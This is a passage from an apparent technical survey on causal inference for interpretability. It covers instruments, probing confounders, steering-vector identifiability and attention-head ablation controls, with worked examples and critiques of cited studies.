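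Applying the nudge exactly at A removes the bypass. A rises by 1, Y rises by 1, and the ratio is correct, but the denominator is just the size of the edit, so the study is an ordinary experiment on A. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses this approach. It treats the selection of features from a model's normal reasoning as observational. For causal claims, it changes the residual stream directly and compares the results with those of matched random features.

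### Neurons that experimenters cannot set

Instruments have a clearer use in neuroscience, because experimenters can rarely set the activity of one neuron without disturbing others. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that most claims about what neurons represent are implicitly claims about mediation, meaning that a stimulus affects behaviour through those neurons. If the recorded neurons were the only route, the stimulus would be a valid instrument for their activity:

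effect of activity on behaviour = Cov(stimulus, behaviour) / Cov(stimulus, activity)

Experimenters usually record only a tiny share of the neurons, and any unrecorded route can make this ratio arbitrarily wrong. The toy network has the same problem if the topic is the stimulus. Most of the topic's influence bypasses A, so the ratio is Cov(U, Y) / Cov(U, A) = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3.

Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make a mediation claim more believable. The neurons' activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing the neurons should eliminate the behaviour, activating them should produce it, and parallel pathways should not carry the same activity. They say such experiments are rare.

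Optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can activate them, offers a better instrument because the experimenter decides when to switch on the light. Jiang and colleagues discuss recordings in which light pulses stimulated a mouse's olfactory bulb on random trials, and the outcome was activity in the piriform cortex. They argue that exclusion holds because only the targeted neurons respond to the light. This argument is reasonable when the treatment is the activity of the whole region, but it does not justify a claim about one neuron within it.

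*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) addresses this harder case. Suppose light activates neurons A and B, but only B is connected to C. The light makes C fire more often, and A fires at the same time, so a simple analysis finds a connection from A to C. The light is not a valid instrument for A because it also affects C through B.

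Their solution uses the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron is less likely to fire again. At first it cannot fire at all, however strong the light. Whether a neuron happens to be refractory when a pulse arrives is close to random if spike times are hard to predict. The instrument is therefore a spike just before the pulse, and the estimator is

effect of a spike = (C's firing rate when the neuron was ready − C's rate when it was refractory) / (the neuron's own rate when ready − its rate when refractory)

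For example, if B fires after 40 per cent of pulses when it is ready and never when it is refractory, and C fires after 9 per cent of pulses when B is ready and 5 per cent when B is refractory, the estimated effect is (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.10, meaning that a spike in B makes C 10 percentage points more likely to fire.

Exclusion can still fail because a neuron is refractory when it has just fired, and that earlier spike may still be influencing C. The state of the wider network can also affect both the timing of the earlier spike and C's activity. Lepperød and colleagues therefore combined the instrument with difference-in-differences, subtracting the same comparison from one short time window earlier. In a simulation of the three neurons, plain regression wrongly indicated a connection from A to C, the instrument alone had a slight negative bias, and the combined method estimated an effect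 close to zero.

The method needed about a million pulses for its estimates to settle, and its errors grew when the light activated a larger share of the network. For inhibitory connections, it was less accurate than an ordinary regression combined with difference-in-differences. Lepperød and colleagues tested it only in simulations because they knew of no suitable recordings with known connections.

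Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using lasers to measure how strongly neurons affect each other throughout a fruit fly's brain. The connectome is a map of which neurons have synapses with which. The effectome is their name for the strength of the causal effects, which the map does not show. In their model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all neurons' activity one time step earlier, plus the effect of the lasers and noise. If the laser's intensity varies randomly with a variance of 1, then

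Cov(laser, stimulated neuron now) = effect of the laser on that neuron

Cov(laser, downstream neuron at the next step) = effect of the laser × effect of the stimulated neuron on the downstream one

Dividing the second by the first gives the connection's strength, even if unrecorded neurons drive both cells. For several stimulated neurons, the same calculation uses matrices and requires at least as many independent lasers as neurons. In principle, this method could also account for the residual stream's bypasses. With two nudges that move A and the other route in different proportions, an analyst could solve for both effects. However, they would need to identify and measure the other route, and a transformer has a great many of them.

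Pospisil and colleagues simulated 121,327 connected neurons and stimulated one of them. The estimates of its effects on the others were right on average but very noisy. Even with the largest sample in the simulation, their total error was greater than if the researchers had estimated every effect as zero. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons have a synapse, so nearly all the true effects were zero, and small errors in estimating them added up.

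The researchers then used the connectome as a prior, a starting estimate that the data can revise. They set each effect's expected value in proportion to the number of synapses, with a negative sign for inhibitory ones, and allowed little variation around zero for unconnected pairs of neurons. This reduced the squared error by at least a factor of ten, and the estimates explained most of the variation in the true effects. The simulation somewhat favoured the prior, because the true effects were simulated as random variations on the same connectome. With enough data, the estimates converge to the truth even if the prior is wrong. Nobody has yet run the full experiment in a fly.

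Real neurons respond nonlinearly, so a neuron's effect on others depends on the brain's current state. Pospisil and colleagues show that in a more realistic model, the estimates approach the Jacobian, the matrix of each neuron's response to a very small change in every other neuron. For an artificial network, standard training software computes these derivatives exactly. The fly researchers need instruments because they can't compute the derivatives this way or set each neuron to a chosen value.

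### Earlier states as instruments

Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, takes an instrument from inside a transformer instead of adding a nudge from outside. The treatment is the network's activation at one position in a sequence, which Luo calls a hidden state, and the outcome is the activation at the next position. With h(t) for a single coordinate of the activation at position t, Luo assumes that

h(t) = w × h(t − 1) + e(t)

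e(t) = c × U(t) + fresh noise

U(t) = ρ × U(t − 1) + other fresh noise

The aim is to estimate w, the effect of the previous state h(t − 1) on the current state h(t). U is an unobserved confounder, c is the strength of its influence, and ρ is the share of U that persists to the next step. Because U persists, it affects both states, which biases an ordinary regression.

Luo's instrument is the state k steps back, h(t − k), with k at least 2. It is relevant because states depend on earlier ones. It is not fully independent of the error, since

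Cov(h(t − k), e(t)) = c × ρ^k × Cov(h(t − k), U(t − k))

If ρ is 0.4, the factor ρ^k falls from 0.16 at two steps back to about 0.01 at five. It never reaches zero, so the instrument is only approximately valid, and more data cannot remove the remaining bias. Going further back makes the instrument closer to valid but also weaker. In Luo's experiments, the F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, fell about tenfold for every two additional steps.

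Luo states that the bias of the estimate is of order ρ^k and that for any k of at least 2 it is smaller than the bias of ordinary regression. The first equation does not support this in general, at least for the simple ratio. The estimate is

Cov(h(t − k), h(t)) / Cov(h(t − k), h(t − 1)) = w + Cov(h(t − k), e(t)) / Cov(h(t − k), h(t − 1))

The numerator of the last term shrinks with ρ^k, but so does the denominator, which measures the instrument's strength, at a rate that depends on both w and ρ. The following values come from working out the covariances with c = 1 and a variance of 1 for both U and the fresh noise in e(t):

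| Instrument | Estimate if w = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4 | Estimate if w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression) | 0.872 | 0.800 |
| h(t − 2) | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| h(t − 3) | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| h(t − 5) | 0.804 | 0.800 |

In the first case, the instrument works well, and the bias roughly halves with each additional step because ρ / w is 0.5. In the second, the confounder persists more strongly than the process, and the instrument doesn't help. The estimate stays at 0.8, although the true value is 0.5. If the variance of the fresh noise in e(t) is 2 instead of 1, longer lags make the estimate worse, raising it from 0.731 with ordinary regression to 0.787 with h(t − 5). Whenever ρ is larger than w, the estimates approach ρ at long lags. Luo's full proofs might add conditions that rule out such cases, but they are in an unpublished extended version, available on request.

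The architecture puts this estimator inside a transformer. An attention mask restricts one module to positions at least k steps back, and a first stage predicts from those positions. A second stage receives this prediction, the first stage's residual and the instrument. During training, Luo stops the second stage's errors from changing the first stage. Without this separation, the model predicted better but lost the causal interpretation, so a lower loss did not indicate a better causal estimate. Giving the second stage the instrument as a separate input is hard to reconcile with the exclusion assumption that the instrument has no separate influence.

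To check the instrument, Luo tested whether the second-stage residuals were correlated with those from two steps earlier. The p-value was above 0.1 at every lag, which Luo takes as confirmation that the instrument is approximately valid. But, as with the tests for parallel trends, failing to detect a correlation is not evidence that there is none. The equations make the errors serially correlated whenever c and ρ are not zero, so the test failed to detect a correlation that Luo had built into the data.

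The second column of the table shows that even unlimited data would not solve this problem. Suppose an analyst estimates w as 0.8 when its true value is 0.5. The residuals h(t) − 0.8 × h(t − 1) have no serial correlation at any lag, because the biased coefficient has absorbed all of it, so checking them would not reveal the error.

All of Luo's experiments use one synthetic process that follows these equations, and Luo names real data as the most important next step. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, the activation at one position does not depend on the activation at the previous position in the same layer. Both are computed from the layer below, where attention can read any earlier position. Information from position t − k can therefore reach position t without passing through t − 1, which violates the exclusion restriction.

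### Steering vectors and input edits

No published study appears to have used an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of an activation in a trained language model. Kim and colleagues came close with image classifiers, using adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them. The treatment was the activations in a middle layer for the altered image, and the instrument was the difference between those activations and the ones for the original image. They argue that this difference is not informative about the prediction without the original activations. Independence is doubtful, though, because an adversarial change is designed for a particular image and network. They used the resulting features to make classifiers more robust, but that does not test whether the instrument was valid.

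For language models, an instrument would be most useful if the supposed cause were a concept that researchers can measure but cannot set exactly, such as the model's confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the closest example in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Steering from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent.

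Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to divide the vector's effect between several routes, rather than treating the vector as an instrument. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2 per cent to changes in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision. They also found a direct effect that neither route explained. The exclusion restriction would require the vector's whole effect to go through confidence. Each unit of steering raised their measure of confidence by 0.11 and lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82, so a rough Wald ratio is −0.82 / 0.11 = −7.5. Their estimate of the effect of confidence, after accounting for the other routes, was −5.15.

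That smaller figure is not a secure benchmark either. The researchers varied the steering but did not separately vary confidence, so something else could influence both confidence and abstention. They also measured confidence as the shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer. The model always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than the best answer. This measure of confidence, the supposed cause, is therefore very close to abstention, the outcome.

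*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how the model's weights are distributed, that adding a steering vector almost always produces activations that no prompt would produce. Therefore, even a steering vector that satisfied the exclusion restriction might only reveal the effect of confidence in states that the model never reaches without steering.

Different steering vectors can also have the same effect on behaviour while doing different things inside the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small changes, where the output responds approximately linearly:

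change in output = J × steering vector

J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the layer's activations. If J × n = 0 for some nonzero vector n, adding any multiple of n to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same observable effect.

The Wald ratio can misstate an activation's effect if the instrument also changes another activation. Suppose a layer has two activations, A and B, and the output is A + B. One steering vector adds 1 to A, and another adds 2 to A and subtracts 1 from B, so both raise the output by 1. Used as an instrument for A, the first vector gives a ratio of 1 / 1 = 1, which is correct. The second gives 1 / 2 = 0.5, which is wrong because part of its effect goes through B. A researcher who sees only the output cannot tell which vector satisfies exclusion.

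Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Two methods of extracting a steering vector for the same trait often gave nearly unrelated or even partly opposed directions, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

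These experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does. Similar trait scores do not mean the outputs were the same. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the model's raw scores for the next token by a distance of 113, and the supposedly neutral addition moved them by another 118. In a test with different kinds of prompts, some differences in trait scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations. The proof also requires a direction that has no effect on later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath inferred that such directions exist from how little the activations varied along them, without checking the Jacobian. The Jacobian changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect with one prompt may have one with another.

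Input edits are no better as instruments for a single activation. A researcher can randomize whether a sentence contains "key" or "keys" and so identify the edit's effect on any activation and on the output. But the new word enters the residual stream at the first layer, so it can affect the output through many components. Dividing the effect on the output by the effect on one activation would attribute the influence of all these components to that activation. An input edit is a valid instrument only if its whole effect on the output passes through the chosen activation, as it does for V in the toy network.

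Comparing several instruments can expose some of these failures. In a linear network, every valid instrument for A gives the same ratio, apart from sampling error. The toy network's three candidates give 1 for V, 1.5 for the upstream nudge and 3 for the topic, so at least two of them are invalid, though the comparison does not show which one to trust. Instruments can also agree and still be invalid, because several steering vectors added at the same layer could share the same bypass and all give the same wrong answer.

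## Does a probe find a concept or something correlated with it?

A probe learns to use anything in the activations that predicts its labels. If most of the formal texts are about medicine, a probe for formal writing may respond to medical vocabulary rather than formality. Probing studies therefore need a way to deal with confounders such as subject matter. An instrument supplies variation unrelated to the confounders, so a researcher does not need to know what they are. Matching and adjustment work without an instrument, but the researcher has to identify the confounders, measure them and compare cases in which they are equal.

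### Choosing what to hold equal

Where matching pairs individual cases, adjustment sorts them into groups with the same value of the confounder, makes the comparison within each group and averages the results. In the toy network from the first section, A = U + V and Y = A + 2U, so the true effect of A on Y is 1. The estimate depends on what the researcher holds equal:

| Held equal | Slope of Y on A |
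|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Topic U | 1 |
| Other property V | 3 |
| Both U and V | No comparison possible |

As before, holding the topic fixed gives the right answer. Among texts with the same V, only the topic can change A, and a rise of 1 in A comes with a rise of 3 in Y. Adjusting for V therefore makes the estimate worse than no adjustment. The researcher cannot tell which row is correct from records of U, V, A and Y alone, and has to know or assume how the topic and V affect the output.

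The same choice affects claims about what A encodes. Suppose 90 per cent of medical texts are formal, 90 per cent of the others are informal, and formality is otherwise unrelated to anything the network computes. At A = −0.5 and A = 1.5, which together cover half the texts, A reveals the topic, so a probe can predict formality with 90 per cent accuracy. At A = 0.5, its accuracy is 50 per cent. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 per cent, although A carries no information about formality beyond what it reveals about the topic. On medical texts alone, half of them formal, the accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

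*Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends also doing the reverse, predicting the activation from properties of the text. In the toy network, regressing A on formality alone gives a coefficient of 0.8. Adding the topic to the regression reduces the coefficient on formality to 0, and the coefficient on the topic is 1. This works only for correlated properties that the researcher thought to include.

### When adjustment leaves nothing to compare

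D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain why adjusting for every available property is not the safest choice. Adjusting for more properties usually makes it more plausible that no confounder remains, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap. They examine strict overlap, which requires every unit's chance of treatment to lie between some number η and 1 − η. If η is 0.1, no classifier can predict the treatment from the adjustment variables with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

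Because of this bound, a probe can be used to test for overlap. Suppose the treatment is whether a head in layer 6 is strongly active, and a researcher wants to adjust for the activations in layer 5. If a probe on layer 5 predicts the treatment with 99 per cent accuracy, η is at most 0.01. Estimates then become very noisy, because the variance contributed by a treated unit is inversely proportional to its chance of treatment, so it is 50 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. Adjusting for all of layer 5, at every position the head can attend to, leaves no overlap, because those activations determine whether the head is strongly active.

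*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) addresses the same problem in estimating how an email's politeness affects how soon the recipient replies. The text of an email determines whether it is polite, so adjusting for the whole text leaves no polite and rude emails to compare. Gui and Veitch train a model to predict the reply time twice for each email, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude. They compare polite emails with rude emails that have the same pair of predictions. This discards wording that reveals only the tone and keeps content that also affects the reply, such as the subject.

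This changes the estimand. Gui and Veitch estimate the effect of politeness through the wording that politeness alone determines, holding the rest of the email fixed. For an activation, a researcher would similarly have to divide the earlier computation into confounders to hold equal and variation to leave free. In the toy network, this means holding U equal and leaving V free. In a real network, the correct division isn't given, so a causal claim about the activation is only as strong as the researcher's argument for the division they chose.

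### Matched data for probes

Researchers often apply matching to a probe's training and test data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish facts a model had learned early from facts it had learned late. To test whether the probe was detecting a simpler property, such as the model's confidence, they removed examples until the early and late facts were balanced on seven statistics of the model's raw output scores. Smaller datasets also reduce accuracy, so they compared the results with probes trained on equally small random samples. Balancing reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. These statistics therefore cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy, though some other difference between early and late facts might.

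*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines a harder case, a probe meant to detect whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions. An earlier such probe scored 69.8 on Wikipedia texts, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. However, the trained-on texts were older than the others, and a classifier can separate such sets by topic and style without access to the model. On models deliberately trained on test questions once or twice, with comparison questions from the same dataset, the earlier probe scored only 54.0 and 51.9.

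Braun requires a comparison set that readers couldn't tell apart from the suspect set by its texts, assuming the model had trained on neither. Randomly splitting the questions before training meets this requirement exactly. The probe must also read the activations before the model receives the answer. Otherwise, the probe could detect that the question is easy for the model, which is a consequence of training on it.

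Even then, small differences between the texts can remain, so Braun subtracts an estimate of how well those differences alone would separate the sets at each layer. This correction was noisier than the random variation in the test. Once Braun accounted for the noise, the p-value of the study's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so it was no longer significant. The method did not detect contamination even in the deliberately contaminated models.

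### Sentences that differ in one grammatical feature

A researcher who can rewrite the input does not have to search for matches. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that changes the gender or number of a noun in a Spanish sentence, along with the words that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. The treatment is the noun's gender and the outcome is its activation vector. The confounders, the noun's dictionary form and its context, are the same in both versions.

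Amini and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over such pairs. They also computed an unmatched difference by subtracting the average activation of feminine nouns in ordinary text from that of masculine nouns. In a multilingual version of the language model BERT, the matched and unmatched differences had a cosine similarity of 0.96 for number and 0.80 for gender, where 1 means the same direction. Confounding therefore seems to have been worse for gender than for number.

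They then checked how well the average effects describe individual sentences. They hid the article, such as "el", and compared the words that another model predicted before and after the edit. For gender, adding the matched average to the original activation removed 86 per cent of the difference between the two sets of predictions, while adding the unmatched average removed 78 per cent. For number, the unmatched average removed slightly more than the matched one, 72 per cent against 70 per cent.

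The overlap requirement limits this method too. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so changing its gender would require a different noun. Amini and colleagues therefore studied gender only in nouns for people and animals.

Ordinary probes also did poorly on the edited sentences. A probe that read the noun's gender from an activation summarising the whole sentence was over 90 per cent accurate on the original test sentences, but only about 60 per cent accurate after Amini and colleagues added the edited ones. If they added one edited version of each sentence, the probe was right on only about 30 per cent of the edited versions. It was probably inferring the original gender from the context. Faulty edits may explain part of the drop, because a native speaker accepted only 73 of 100 sampled edits. Training on edited sentences improved the probes, but they still fell well short of their original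 accuracy.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018:

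| Probe | Layer | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large neural network barely outperformed the linear probe on the real task but was much better at memorising. Probes on layer 1 had higher accuracy but lower selectivity than probes on layer 2, possibly because it is easier to identify the word from its layer 1 activation. The high accuracy on layer 1 may therefore come partly from memorising each word's usual part of speech.

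*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task also dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, so low selectivity alone does not mean that the probe is too powerful.

Many recent studies shuffle the labels across examples instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted the evidence available for an answer into three classes. Their accuracy was between 69 and 91 per cent with the real labels and averaged 33 per cent with shuffled ones. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the text, including the confounders. A probe that relies entirely on a confounder would therefore also lose accuracy when the labels are shuffled. *Examining Social Attribution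 in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the labels too, but it also reduces the activations to 64 random combinations of their coordinates and, separately, trains a classifier on the surface text alone. The surface-text classifier is more informative about confounding because it measures how well the labels can be predicted without the model.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, defined the contribution of the language model as a causal effect. They trained a small transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data showed the robot's first and last states but not the ones in between, which the probe then had to predict. Ideally, they would have trained a second model in a world where the commands meant something else. They avoided this cost by keeping the model and changing the probe's labels:

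model's contribution = accuracy on the true states − accuracy on the states under altered commands

Under the altered commands, "turn right" means "turn left", "turn left" means "move" and "move" means "turn right". Jin and Rinard prove that if the altered task is no harder for a probe to learn than the true one, a positive difference means the model's training contributed to the probe's accuracy. That condition is plausible here because the commands only exchange meanings.

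The adjustment reversed one of their comparisons. Their most complex probe reached about 51 per cent on states after 6 to 10 commands and 58 per cent on earlier and later ones, but the model contributed about 15 percentage points to the first figure and only 7 to the second. The choice of altered world also matters. Exchanging only "left" and "right" gave differences around zero, apparently because the robot's path was then usually a mirror image of the true one.

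This method is hard to apply to ordinary language because it requires an alternative world that would have produced different text. Jin and Rinard point out that it is unclear what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Networks with random weights

Confounding by the input also affects comparisons between whole networks. A common similarity measure tabulates how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, then compares the two tables. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that the first layers of two networks with random weights scored 0.99 on this measure, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images scored 0.95. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations even in a random network, so both tables partly reflect how similar the images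 are.

Cui and colleagues remove this influence by regression:

adjusted table = network's table − α × table of similarities between the images themselves

Here α is the coefficient that minimizes the remainder. After the adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The method assumes that the images' similarities affect the activations linearly and additively. It also discards any similarity between the images that both networks learned to preserve, so its estimand is what the networks have in common beyond the input, rather than their overall similarity.

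Random networks have since become a common baseline for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The 2025 paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

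A random network is not a neutral baseline, however. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear model could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in 13 image-recognition networks. In 10 of them, trained layers preserved less of their input on average than random layers did. A layer that scores below a random network may therefore still have learned something.

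Spiridonov and colleagues also copied one property at a time from the trained weights to random ones. In one network, ResNet50, training appeared to make almost no difference, changing the share of variance recovered by an average of −0.003. This small total combined larger effects in opposite directions. Copying the directions the trained weights respond to raised the share by 0.035, while copying the strengths of those responses lowered it by 0.021 and copying how often the neurons are active lowered it by 0.022.

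Their study is about reconstructing inputs, and a random baseline is less useful for identifying which concept a probe has found. In the example of formal medical texts, a trained network that encodes topic would probably also predict formality better than a random network.

### Removing a concept or replacing it

Some researchers use a probe to edit the property it detects and then observe the model's output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score such edits on completeness, meaning how fully the target property changes, and selectivity, meaning how little other properties change. Selectivity here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's. They combine the two as

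reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to leave alone was the number of the other noun, "keys". Separate probes judged the edits. Canby and colleagues trained these probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were statistically independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other. The following are the results for three of the six methods they tested in the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

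| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes directions that predict number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Uses the same directions to switch to the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the activation until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger edits generally improved completeness but reduced selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods such as FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its method achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than three others on most of the tests, but it still lost some selectivity.

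INLP and AlterRep score differently even though they use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a concept, as INLP does, is an ill-defined treatment. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The probes used to evaluate the edit were therefore never trained on an activation like the one removal is supposed to produce, which may partly explain INLP's low scores.

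BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time before the edits, and nearly always chose the wrong one after AlterRep switched the subject's number in the last layer. This is evidence that the edited directions affect the output, but because the selectivity was 0.72, some of the effect could come from changes to the other noun's number.

### Information the model does not use

Without such an edit, even a well-controlled probe may find information that no later layer reads.

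Suppose the toy network's output is Y = βA + 2U, with β unknown. A probe that reads the topic from A is right on 75 per cent of texts because it is certain about half of them and guesses on the rest. Matched texts, control tasks and random networks can rule out other explanations for this accuracy, but none of these checks involves Y. The probe's results would be the same if β were 1, or if β were 0 and the network computed A without using it.

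## What should an ablated head or feature be compared with?

Ablation distinguishes these two cases in the toy network, where setting A to zero changes the output on every text if β is 1 and on none if β is 0. In a trained network, though, removing almost any component changes the output a little, partly because later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. A fall in performance may reflect this general damage rather than anything specific to the component.

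An ablation study already has both potential outcomes for each text, so its control group is for comparing components. A claim that certain heads carry out a task implies that removing them does more harm than removing other heads would. Removing one average head is a weak comparison. Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts.

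### Why the largest effects are exaggerated

Researchers often look for important heads by ablating every head and keeping those with the largest effects. Each measured effect is partly real and partly due to chance in the sample of texts, so choosing the largest favours heads whose measured effects are too high by chance. *MUSE* (2025), which is about experiments with many treatments, calls this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds the same bias in rankings of language models and traces the idea to auctions for oil leases.

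Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect, but each measurement contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest measured effects will average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.11 nats. On new texts, the same five heads will average about zero. Selecting heads on one half of the data and measuring their effects on the other half therefore removes this selection bias.

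In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), an ablation reduced the model's response to visual illusions by 43.8 per cent on the 35 images that the researchers had used to choose what to ablate. The median reduction on held-out images was 21.8 per cent when they held out one image at a time and 8.7 per cent when they held out a fifth of the images. The paper attributes the smaller held-out reductions to selection. But all 140 chosen channels stayed the same from fold to fold, so the ablation hardly changed. Much of the difference may instead come from measuring the reductions as percentages, which are erratic when the response is close to zero, as it was in some folds.

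### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, combined held-out data with matched controls. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the target task, the model reads four random words and then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ablate each of the 144 heads separately on 100 examples and record the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word.
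2. Select the five heads with the largest falls.
3. Measure the average effect of these five heads on 100 other examples.
4. Draw 1,000 control sets of five heads and compute the same average for each. One version draws from all 144 heads. A layer-matched version replaces each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer.
5. Count the control sets whose effect is at least as large as that of the selected heads.

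If k of B control sets reach the selected heads' effect, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers treats the selected set as one more draw, so p is never zero. The smallest possible p is about 0.001 with 1,000 draws and 0.5 with one draw, so a single random control can never show that a set of heads is unusual.

The selected heads had an average held-out effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. No control set of either kind reached 0.412, so p was 0.001 for both. An effect of this size lowers the correct word's probability from a typical 0.44 to 0.29. The winner's curse was probably small, since the heads' effects on the two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, so without the layer-matched control, the result might only have shown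 that early heads matter more.

The random sets could include the selected heads, which makes that comparison slightly conservative. An average of 0.029 nats over 144 heads totals about 4.2 nats, and the five selected heads account for 2.1 of those. The other 139 therefore average about 0.015 nats.

Huang set heads to zero one at a time, so the procedure could miss two heads that can substitute for each other. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero might also change the size of the measured effect.

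Huang measured log-probability because accuracy on the copying task was already 99.5 per cent, and ablating a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found two such cases in other models, where ablation narrowed the correct answer's lead but left accuracy essentially unchanged.

An error in the editing code could have undermined all of this. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector, then mixes them by multiplying the vector by a matrix called the output projection. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a "head" after this step. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry after the projection gives (0, 2), which does not correspond to removing either head.

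Across the 144 heads, the faulty effects correlated with the correct ones at only 0.057, and the two methods selected sets of five heads with none in common. In causal inference terms, consistency failed because the treatment applied was not the treatment claimed. Matched controls would not expose the error, since the program would edit the control heads in the same wrong way. Huang's corrected code includes a test that the edit zeroes one head's output and leaves all others unchanged.

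### A difference-in-differences between tasks

The selected heads could still be generally important and have no special role in copying. To check this, Huang ablated them on an arithmetic task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, and subtracted the effect:

specificity = (copying before − copying after) − (arithmetic before − arithmetic after)

This is a difference-in-differences that compares two tasks, instead of two groups, before and after the ablation. Huang then compared the result with the same quantity for random heads. The arithmetic effects below are calculated from the reported copying effects and differences.

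| | Effect on copying | Effect on arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

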